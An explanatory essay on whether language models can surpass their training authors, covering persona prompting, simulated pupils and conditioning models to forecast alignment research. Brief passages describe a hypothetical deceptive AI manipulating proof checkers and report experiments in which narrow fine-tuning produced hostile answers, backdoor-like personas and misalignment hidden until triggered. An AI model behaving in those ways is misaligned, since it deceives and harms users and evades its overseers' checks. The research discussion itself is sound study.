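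The chess models received only the moves, as text. Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish. The model trained on players up to 1300 also reached about 1500. Both models surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the common experience of weak players, who can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move.

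The model trained on players rated up to 1500 may have failed to surpass them because their moves were less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players did agree with one another more often, but this could be measured only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. That excludes most of the middle of the game, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

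Abreu and colleagues tested how much a model can gain by pooling its authors' knowledge. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so the model couldn't have learned them beforehand, and simulated experts who wrote about them. When 100 experts each had only 20 percent of the facts right but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

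When non-experts share a misconception, voting fails, but the model can still learn the right answer if most of the text on a topic comes from people who know it. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that surpassing both in this way requires

average of [score of a − score of b] × [P(a | question) − P(b | question)] > 0

where P(a | question) is the probability that text on that question came from a. For example, a lawyer and a doctor satisfy the condition if each writes mostly about their own field. In the experiments, experts who each knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts could together teach a model nearly all of them, provided that there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

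Joining facts from different experts was harder. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but no expert knows both. The model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, even though it got nearly all the separate facts right. Its score rose to over 60 percent when it was allowed to write out the intermediate step.

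In all of these experiments, some author supplied each piece of the answer. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Voting may suit chess better than essays, because it removes unusual strengths along with unusual mistakes. A brilliant opening sentence that only one author would write loses to a conventional one.

### Asking for the world's best researcher

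*Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes prompting a model for text by an author more capable than any in its training data. The proposal concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and assumes an idealised model that stays accurate whatever it is conditioned on. Each prompt combines observations about the world, which the model takes as true, with the beginning of a text.

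The first prompt includes no observations. It introduces Alice, who calls herself the world's best alignment researcher and then answers questions in an interview. Jermyn points out that even if Alice's answers score well on a set of test problems, the model could be portraying any of several Alices. Aligned Alice is as helpful and capable as she seems. Confused Alice is an overconfident human who happened to do well on the test. Deceptive Alice is an AI with harmful goals that is playing along.

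To make Confused Alice less likely, Jermyn adds the observation that Alice has proved 132 theorems, and includes the proofs. Few overconfident people could do that. But a list of theorems humans have already proved can't specify an Alice much more capable than the best humans, so the next version replaces them with 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment. According to the prompt, three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The solutions themselves aren't included, so the person writing the prompt doesn't need to know how to solve the problems.

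Bayes' rule shows what these additions do. The odds of two explanations change in proportion to how probable each one makes the evidence. Suppose that for every able Alice who would write the opening line, there are 1,000 overconfident ones and one fabricated one, who did not do the work that the prompt attributes to her. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and each row starts from the odds in the first row.

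| What the prompt says about Alice | Chance if she is overconfident | Chance if she is able | Chance if she is fabricated | Odds, overconfident : able : fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is the world's best researcher | – | – | – | 1,000 : 1 : 1 |
| She proved 132 known theorems | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 : 1 : 1 |
| She solved 47 open problems | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 : 1 : 1,000 |

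With the additions, the overconfident Alice goes from a thousand times as likely as the able one to a hundredth as likely. But the last prompt also makes a fabricated record a thousand times as likely as a real one. Even a brilliant researcher would so rarely solve 47 open problems that initially negligible explanations can become the most likely.

The explanations that matter depend on the prompt. If it credits Alice with 132 proofs, she might have copied them from textbooks. She might also be a fine mathematician who is bad at alignment research, since the proofs are evidence of skill at alignment only to the extent that the two abilities are correlated. An ordinary language model might continue a report of 47 solved problems as science fiction or a hoax. Jermyn's idealised model rules out fiction by taking the observations as true, but the observations cover only the claims and the checks.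 The checkers could have been wrong or, as Jermyn notes, Alice could have manipulated them. She could also be an AI, and no one could tell from proofs whether an AI has good or bad intentions.

To guard against manipulated checks, Jermyn proposes beginning the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs, then checking them independently. At the odds in the last row, about one interview in 1,000 features the able Alice. If she gives a correct proof half the time, a user would need about 2,000 interviews to get one, which is practical with an automatic proof checker. The user would then be relying mainly on the checker, and the story about Alice would help only if it made correct proofs more common than a plain request would.

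All of this assumes that the model can write the proof when it portrays an able Alice. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined a more direct prompt, an introduction to an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), which the model would then continue. The commenter thought it conceivable that the model would write a valid proof even if no human in the training data could have written one. The comment concerns a model trained only to predict text, but developers now also train models on synthetic data and with human feedback, among other methods, as a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post noted in 2024.

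## What happens when a prompt asks for an expert or a genius

Alice is part of a thought experiment about an idealised model. People make a simpler version of the same request to real models when they begin a prompt with "You are an expert economist", hoping for a better answer. Researchers have measured the effects of such prompts, and also of prompts that imply an author less able than the model.

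### Continuing poor work

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. The prompt showed Codex some example code before asking for more. Some examples were sound, while others contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early or a single wrong character, so the program often ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. Codex wrote buggier code after seeing the buggy examples than after seeing the sound ones.

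The gap between prompts with buggy examples and prompts with sound ones grew with model size. This may be because larger models are better at recognising what sort of programmer wrote the code they are continuing. Mere confusion from the bugs is a less likely explanation, since larger models usually cope better with messy input. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped only a little. It also wrote worse code after no examples than after sound ones, so a plain request didn't bring out its full ability.

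The OpenAI researchers considered whether buggy prompts were so unusual that they impaired the model's performance. They thought this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. As one remedy, they suggest labeling the training code by quality and then requesting the high-quality label, much as Korbak and colleagues later did with their "good" marker.

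*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports far larger drops, but they are weaker evidence that models imitate the author of a prompt. Four models had to finish half-written programs. When the first half was sound, their first attempt passed the tests between 41 and 55 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the first half contained a potential bug, they passed between 0.5 and 3 percent of the time, worse than when they started from scratch. But a bug in the first half can make a program fail even if the second half is good. The researchers suspect that the models overlooked the bugs or couldn't work around them, and neither would mean that the models were imitating a careless programmer.

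### Playing a child

Other researchers have explicitly asked models to write as a less able author, which Codex was not asked to do. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the child's side of a conversation with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often answer "the drawer", because they don't yet understand that Maxi can believe something false.

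Across 1,296 trials with simulated children aged one to six, older children generally gave more correct answers and used longer sentences. The language was sometimes more childlike than the reasoning. For example, one simulated one-year-old named the right place in baby talk, answering "Cup-cup! Choco!" GPT-4 mostly got the chocolate task right even when playing one-year-olds, and Milička and colleagues suspect this was because of its later training with human feedback.

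In another trial, the prompt asked first for an explanation from an expert in child psychology and then for the child's lines. The child answered "Cupboard!", followed by a note explaining that a two-year-old can't yet understand that Maxi doesn't know about the move. The model was trying to give a wrong answer but gave the right one. Playing someone less able takes some skill, because the model has to work out which mistake that person would make.

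Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found a similar effect of age. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to describe 196 types of car as people of different ages would. They then removed the cars' names and had a separate model use the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. The second model was right about 4 percent of the time when ChatGPT had written as a two-year-old and 54.9 percent when it had written as a twenty-year-old.

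Newer models can be very bad at imitating someone less capable. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) collected over 71,000 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, of which 68.7 percent were correct. They then told six language models to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old would, adding that the pupil might not always answer correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5 percent. Even GPT-4o mini, a much smaller and older model, scored 95.8 percent. The models' scores were bunched near the top and varied much less than the pupils' did. Random guessing scored only 37.8 percent, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

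Balog and Bakken brought the simulated scores much closer to the real ones by restricting the information the model could use. The model first extracted a limited number of statements from the text, as a stand-in for a child's working memory, and then had to answer from those statements alone.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, gave models more detailed instructions listing what a pupil knew and which misconceptions the pupil should keep. All 130 conversations they studied between human teachers and simulated pupils contained at least one departure from the instructions. Most departures made the pupil too competent. In a lesson on subtraction, 66.9 percent of departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had. In another 12.4 percent, the pupil noticed a misconception or learned something when the instructions ruled that out.

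Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments at which the simulated pupils had shown too much competence. When GPT-5.3, which had played the pupils in the subtraction lesson, saw only the teacher's last question, it again showed too much competence 61.7 percent of the time. With the earlier conversation included, the rate rose to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how they presented the conversation. Testing a simulated pupil with a single question can therefore make it look more faithful than it would be in a real lesson.

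The two studies disagree about stronger models. Balog and Bakken found that more capable models behaved less like children. Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally slipped less, although more reasoning effort led to more slips when the model saw the conversation. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues spelled out the mistakes, so a model that was better at following instructions had specific ones to follow. "Act like a fifth-grader" requires the model to work out which questions a ten-year-old would miss.

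Researchers who build simulated pupils call this problem the competence paradox. According to *StudentSim* (2026), a model's habits of reasoning and being helpful override the description of a pupil who knows less. In one study it cites, teachers found the simulated pupils too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should specify exactly what a simulated pupil knows, but it doesn't test this with learners.

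Asking a model to predict what a particular learner will answer may work better than asking it to play the learner. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that when models play a pupil, each model portrays the same generic student, whose accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. Suppose a cyclist rides to a village at 30 km/h and back at 60 km/h. The average speed is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but many learners would average the two speeds and answer 45. To predict that answer, the model has to know how to calculate average speed and where this learner goes wrong. This knowledge makes the simulated errors more faithful, whereas in role-play, knowing the correct method can make the answers too accurate.

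This difference matters for any plan that treats a language model as a predictor. Codex, which was trained only to predict text, lowered the quality of its output without being told to. Chat models, which are further trained to be helpful, often fail to do this even when the prompt tells them to.

### Asking for an expert

If a chat model ignores an instruction to know less, an instruction to know more might also have little effect. Early results looked encouraging, however. Salewski and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. They asked the model which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. It did best as an expert in the exam's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated one.

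But a prompt that names an unrelated expert implicitly asks for worse answers. Someone who asks a historian about computer science should expect mistakes, so the gap could arise because the unrelated expert lowers the score rather than because the relevant one raises it. The experiment's neutral prompts don't settle this, because they also named a persona, such as "average student".

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. None of the roles did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than mismatched roles.

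Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role separately for each question would greatly improve accuracy. This result needs some caution because the best role is picked using the correct answers. If ten roles each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time. They also trained a classifier to choose a good role in advance, but for most models it did little better than picking one at random, so the best role for a question seems to be largely a matter of luck.

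Results since then are mixed but give little support to the idea that naming an expert makes a model more capable. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details in the role, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) separated tasks that depend on knowledge from tasks that depend on presentation. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6 percent without a role, 68.0 percent with a short description of an expert and 66.3 percent with a long one. On open-ended tasks scored out of 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding.

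Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, gives less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. Mistral-7B answered correctly without a role, but when given the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions and makes it worse at recalling facts.

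Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Almost any role improved these models' performance in reasoning, coding and science. An expert matched to the subject helped little or no more than a random one, so Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt. Comparing matching and random roles is a useful control for any claim about expertise, because if "You are a poet" helps with physics as much as "You are a physicist" does, the model is not drawing on a physicist's ability.

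*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows three of the qualities and the overall average.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
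|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| A general expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| An expert chosen to fit the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The expert's answers were deeper and harder to read, but no more accurate. They also tended to be longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, and a language model judge may wrongly score some of that as depth. Overall, the fitted expert scored slightly higher than no role on advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on explanations, such as how interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44).

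### Why playing up is harder

A simple calculation explains part of the asymmetry. Suppose a prompt makes the model predict text by author f with probability P(f | prompt), and that author f would answer a share a(f) of the questions correctly. If the model can answer at most a share m when it does its best, its accuracy is roughly

accuracy = Σ P(f | prompt) × min(a(f), m), summed over the authors f

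Suppose a model can score at most m = 90 percent on a test. A prompt that convincingly implies a child who would score 40 percent lowers the model's score by 50 points from that maximum. A prompt that implies a professor who would score 97 percent still yields only 90, because the model can't give answers it has no way of finding. If the model already scores 89 percent with an ordinary prompt, the professor prompt raises its score by at most one point.

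Chat models are probably in this position, since their developers train them to answer as well as they can without special encouragement. Codex had more room for improvement, because it wrote better code after sound examples than after none. But telling it to write correct code helped little after buggy examples. Sound code is evidence of a good programmer, whereas anyone can ask for correct code. Anyone can also claim to be an expert. Plenty of text by people who do so is wrong, but most of it sounds expert, so a model that has learned this will respond to the word "expert" by changing its style more than its accuracy.

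A chat model may also keep predicting what its usual assistant character would write, even when the prompt gives it another role. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a human role and then asked whether it was a language model. One reply began, "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from the assistant character, the model denied being a language model. A prompt that asks for a genius may therefore produce the assistant's impression of a genius, which may be no cleverer than the assistant.

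Milička and colleagues argue that asking for an expert has a limit even if the prompt works perfectly, because a faithful simulation of a human expert includes the expert's mistakes. But chat models simulating Norwegian pupils failed to reproduce even the mistakes the prompt asked for, which shows that they aren't faithful in this sense. The argument is stronger for a model that only predicts text. To get superhuman work from such a model, a prompt would have to imply an author better than any human expert, as Sutskever proposed. These studies don't test his proposal directly, because their expert roles were all ordinary professions. They do make it less promising, since a request for a familiar kind of expert should be much easier to meet than a request for a superhuman author.

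### Inferring a character from narrow evidence

Besides ability, a model's text suggests an author's character and historical period, and a little fine-tuning can change both. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did so on these questions.

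The most informative control kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The hostile answers disappeared. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it, since slipping a flaw into someone's program without telling them is harmful in a way that helping a teacher with an example is not.

Under Bayes' rule, such evidence could add up quickly. Suppose one programmer in 100 is malicious, and malicious programmers leave a flaw in half their programs, while honest ones leave a flaw in one in 20. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. The odds start at 1 to 99, are about even after two flawed programs and reach about ten to one after three. A model that learned to predict code from many programmers would predict better if it made this inference, and fine-tuning on thousands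 of flawed programs would push it far toward assuming malice. This is an interpretation of the result, since fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights and need not follow Bayes' rule.

The inference can also be about a period or a particular person. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. In other contexts, the model then behaved as though it were the nineteenth century, for instance naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that all fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, though no single detail identified him. The model took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

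Ordinary tests may miss such a shift. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies for the insecure-code effect can only hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. These remedies include mixing the flawed code with examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, and training on such examples afterwards.

These experiments provide better evidence than the expert prompts do that models infer a source from text, because nobody told the models to be malicious or Victorian. The inference also went far beyond the training examples, since training on code affected what models said about politics, and training on birds affected what they said about telegraphs. But the models inferred kinds of author that their original training data already described. Villains and nineteenth-century writers are common in books, whereas a scientist far better than any who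 has lived appears mostly in fiction. The inference also isn't limited to the attribute the user cares about, so text that implies a brilliant author may imply other things about that author, perhaps including that the author is an AI.

### New mathematics on request

Models now produce work that goes beyond what people have achieved, but it's hard to tell how much conditioning contributes. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its output into 372 groups of related results, including full solutions and partial progress. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model got a single prompt for most problems.

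OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checkable proofs, reported in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with such proofs. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

No mathematician has produced new results on this scale, so OpenAI can now ask its model for superhuman mathematics and sometimes get it. This removes one possible objection to Sutskever's argument, the objection that a network that starts from human writing can never exceed what humans have written. But it doesn't show that asking for a better author produced these results.

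A problem statement calls for a solution without specifying who wrote it. A model that predicted the most likely continuation might well follow an unsolved problem with a discussion of why it is hard, since that is what usually follows one in print. Developers also no longer rely on prediction alone. They commonly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which rewards a model for correct answers whether or not a person would have written them. If OpenAI trained this model that way, the model could have surpassed its data by trying many times and learning from the results, much as the shirt-folding robot improved on its earlier attempts.

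The model also had time to work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of the computation ChatGPT Pro uses for thinking. In that time a model can try an approach, find the error and start again. Search similarly improved the chess model Allie, without a prompt asking for a stronger player.

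An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would take a model trained only to predict text and give it the same open problems in two forms, one plain and one introduced as the work of a mathematician better than any alive. They would allow equal time for both and check the proofs. If the model solved problems in the second form that it did not solve in the first, the improvement would be due to the description of the author. Running the same comparison on OpenAI's model would show whether such a description still helps after the rest of its training, but outside researchers can't do that until the model is released.

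## Asking a predictive model for a future in which alignment succeeded

A prompt can give ordinary authors more time instead of asking for a more talented author. Alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, may take more years of research than people have before very powerful systems arrive. But if a model only predicts what people would observe under given circumstances, a user could describe a world in which researchers had the years they needed, ask for the paper they wrote at the end, and read it today.

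Adam Jermyn proposed this in 2022 in *Conditioning Generative Models*, the post that also introduced Alice. Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* followed that July. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), described what the model would have to be like. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues gave the fullest account in 2023.

Jose explains why a forecaster might be safer than a system that pursues a goal. A system built to maximise the number of paperclips might do anything to get more of them. A forecaster told only that someone has a lot of paperclips will probably describe a trip to a shop, because that is the most likely way to get them. The hope is that a forecaster told that alignment has been solved will similarly describe people doing research.

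### Training data as a camera

Hubinger and colleagues start from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and others, in which a camera films a diamond in a vault and a model learns to predict what the camera will show. To predict well, the model must represent the world internally, including things outside the picture, such as a thief in the corridor who may soon enter the vault. It must also represent the camera, which determines how the state of the world becomes an image.

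For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write things down, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a program collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. The date someone wrote a text is another hidden fact the model has to estimate.

When such a model receives an observation, it infers what probably caused it and then predicts what else those causes would produce. The inference can run backwards in time. If people dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely in the ground yesterday. The user chooses the observation but not the inferred cause, which also depends on the model's other information. If the observation is that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he moved back home to family, while a model with the information that he grew up there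 might infer an earthquake.

A user of such a model can condition only on what is observed, using what Hubinger and colleagues call observation conditionals. The user can specify that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not that the diamond is there, because a thief could take it and put a screen with its picture in front of the lens. A user can likewise condition on a published paper that claims to solve alignment, but not on the paper being right. Adding praise from experts or a successful computer check would make a correct paper more likely, but those are still observations, as is a label giving the web address where the paper appeared.

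Christiano and others hoped to find a method for extracting what a predictive model itself represents as true. Hubinger and colleagues ask what people could safely do with a predictive model if nobody finds such a method.

### From a textbook to five years of a forum

Jermyn's most ambitious prompt describes a world that bans research on more capable machine learning in 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, a limit that some processors of the late 1970s exceeded. Humanity spends 2 percent of its income on alignment for 2,000 years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook with proofs that its methods work, and over the next century proof-checking machines and independent readers confirm it. The prompt ends by introducing the textbook's contents.

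If this worked, the user would get 2,000 years of research from a world with no advanced AI to interfere with it. The proposal assumes that the model stays accurate however strange the condition is, and that people could solve the alignment problem in that time. As a safeguard, Jermyn suggests sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. This would expose mistakes that vary between samples, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

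The ban also contradicts the model's training data about the years since 2000. In a July 2022 follow-up, Jermyn worried that a model might drift back towards real history. Given a past without an industrial revolution, it might still write about aeroplanes, because its training data are full of them. Jermyn therefore turned to conditions that concern only the time after the training data end.

The simplest request is for the posts that will appear over the next five years on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish alignment work. This request doesn't depend on any unusual event. It would give readers a five-year head start if the model can forecast research that far ahead and no harmful AI writes the posts.

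A user could also specify that researchers spend more of their time on certain problems. This should bring more progress where it matters, if the user picks the right problems and the shift is small enough to be plausible. Or the user could let the five years pass and ask for a post about what researchers wish they had done instead. Such a post could reveal which approaches fail without anyone having to try them, but only if the model can predict which ones fail.

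Users can run these requests many times in parallel. Fifty forecasts of five years each contain 250 years of a research community's work, but none contains a result that takes six years of consecutive steps. To get longer forecasts, Jermyn proposes conditioning the model on an event that delays AI, such as a US ban on exporting designs for machine-learning chips. Factories abroad make most of these chips, so manufacturers would need some years to build new factories in the United States. This would allow a few more years of research before powerful AI is likely, assuming that a chip shortage would slow AI but not alignment research.

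Lucassen and Hubinger describe how a user might impose such conditions by writing fake press statements, news articles and research papers about a sudden worldwide agreement to work on alignment. The user would then add a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" and let the model write the paper. They recommend the broadest condition that would produce the desired result, because every extra detail makes the story less likely.

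They also point out that the model returns only text. Forecasting a plan achieves little if its value lies in a new treaty or a generation of well-trained researchers, although an instruction manual or a long interview might convey some of that value. But the researchers in the forecast don't need to save their own world, since a solution that arrives too late for them could still be in time for the reader.

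Every version of the proposal requires the model to solve the problem itself, since it can't predict the text of an undiscovered proof without finding the proof. Jose worries that a model strong enough for this may come only after other developers have built dangerous AI, so Jose also considers more modest uses of weaker models, such as criticising a proposal or expanding a draft.

### A small trial with GPT-3.5

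Hubinger and colleagues tried a very simple version of this on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model continued, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem", followed by a general essay on setting goals for AI systems. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and outlined what the report would cover.

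The first result makes sense as a forecast, because anyone who came across an article with that title in 2023 should have expected it not to contain a solution. The second shows that a few words about the source can change the kind of document the model writes.

The comparison doesn't show that the research got better. The second text promises principles and strategies but gives none that a researcher could use, and a poor report can make the same promise as a good one. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. They took one output for each title, from a model with training beyond prediction. Under the same settings, the version without that training mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text. To measure quality, someone would have to give both versions a problem with a checkable answer. They would also have to try the name of an unrelated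 institute, in case any official-sounding source has the same effect.

An earlier draft used a future date instead of the ARC label. Hubinger and colleagues removed that example after further trials made them doubt that the date had a real effect.

### A forecast or a story with a future date

Ordinary training data give a model good evidence that a future date is a sign of fiction. The data contain many texts set later than they were written, and all of them are novels, forecasts, jokes or errors rather than real documents from the future. Someone who requests a forum post from 2050 may therefore get a present-day author's idea of one.

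Hubinger and colleagues think models of the time mostly did this. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when told to write from a later date. They also asked a related model whether newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it was inconsistent and might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100.

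They suggest two changes to training. One is to label every text with its true date and web address. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would carry the label 1949, so the model could learn the difference between when a text is set and when it was written. A label of 2050 would then request a text actually written in 2050. They advise developers never to put a false label in the training data, so that the model has no reason to treat a future label as fake. Even so, the model might ignore a label of 2050 because it lies outside the range seen in training, like a grade or a return higher than any in the data.

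The other change is to train on texts in the order people wrote them, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. This provides few examples of predicting far ahead, since twenty years of data contain about 7,300 steps of one day but only four separate steps of five years. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that reliably predicts short steps could probably learn to predict longer ones, but they are less sure it would do so without further training.

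### What tests of dates and labels have found

Telling a model the year can change what it says about the date without changing how it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and checks whether they continue in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which a model switches shows where it places the present. In 13 models trained only to predict text, the switch came on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

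They then fine-tuned a small model on examples that began by stating the current year, and tested it with 351 other years. It named the stated year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verbs switched tense at the right year only 1.7 percent of the time.

| Year given in the prompt | Year the model names | Year at which its verbs switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
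| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

Even when this model is told that the year is 2058, it tends to write about 2040 as if it were in the future. Size helped some models, but not reliably. The largest Qwen 3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, and the 9-billion-parameter version both named the year correctly every time, but the larger model got the tense right for 53 percent of the years and the smaller one for only 1 percent. A few words are a narrow test, and a long prompt full of details about 2058 might work better than a date alone. But the result fits the suspicion that asking for a text from a future year produces a present-day text with a different date on it.

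Models have similar trouble when they must assume a history that differs from the real one. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes tests in which three models had to answer as if they knew of nothing that happened after a given date. They changed their answers appropriately about 82.5 percent of the time when the question was directly about a later fact, but 19.2 percent of the time when a later event only affected the answer. For example, a model limited to 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

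Models that write out their reasoning did much better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51 percent. Jermyn's textbook would require far more of this, because a model would have to remove every consequence of modern computing from 2,000 years of history, including those the prompt doesn't mention.

Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping later text out of the training data. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model on text one year at a time and saving a copy for each year from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents another series of models with fixed cutoff years.

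*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) had models complete a list of US presidents to confirm that no later information had leaked into them. No model named the winner of an election held after its data ended. For five elections, the researchers used models whose data stopped before the vote, and in three cases the model named the president already in office. As forecasts, those three answers are a small example of models extending the present instead of predicting a change.

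Such models would allow a direct test of Jermyn's idea. Researchers could ask a model trained on data up to 2019 for the Alignment Forum's posts of 2024 and compare them with the real ones. The DatedGPT models have around a billion parameters, which is probably too few to write useful research, so the test would need a larger model. The test would also need a strict measure of success. *Time-R1* (2025) reports that a model's news item for January 2025, about AI and technology stocks, scored 0.67 for similarity with a real headline from about that time. But an item on that subject would have resembled headlines from many other months too.

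Training a model in time order can weaken its use of date labels. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, invented 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained models on their records. Models trained on the records in random order learned to use the year and answered well about every period, while those trained in time order did well on the latest period but forgot the earlier ones. The models trained in time order also made little use of the year, because a person's employer rarely changes from one record to the next, so the date adds almost nothing to the prediction.

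The two changes that Hubinger and colleagues suggest may therefore work against each other, since training a model in time order makes it much less useful for the model to learn what a date label means. Zhao and Zhu did find that models trained in time order needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new fact, which could help a developer keep a forecaster up to date. But the experiment tested recall and updating, and the models went through the whole sequence five times, so after the first pass they were no longer predicting a future they hadn't seen.

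Labels for a text's source have worked better. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90 percent of training (*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*). On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7 percent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Using a made-up address to suit each of ten tests raised the average score slightly, from 56.7 to 57.2 percent.

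A label can work even without any training examples, which is encouraging because a future date has none either. But an invented address such as factquizmaster.com is made of familiar words that suggest what the page contains, whereas a model can infer very little about the state of research from "2050".

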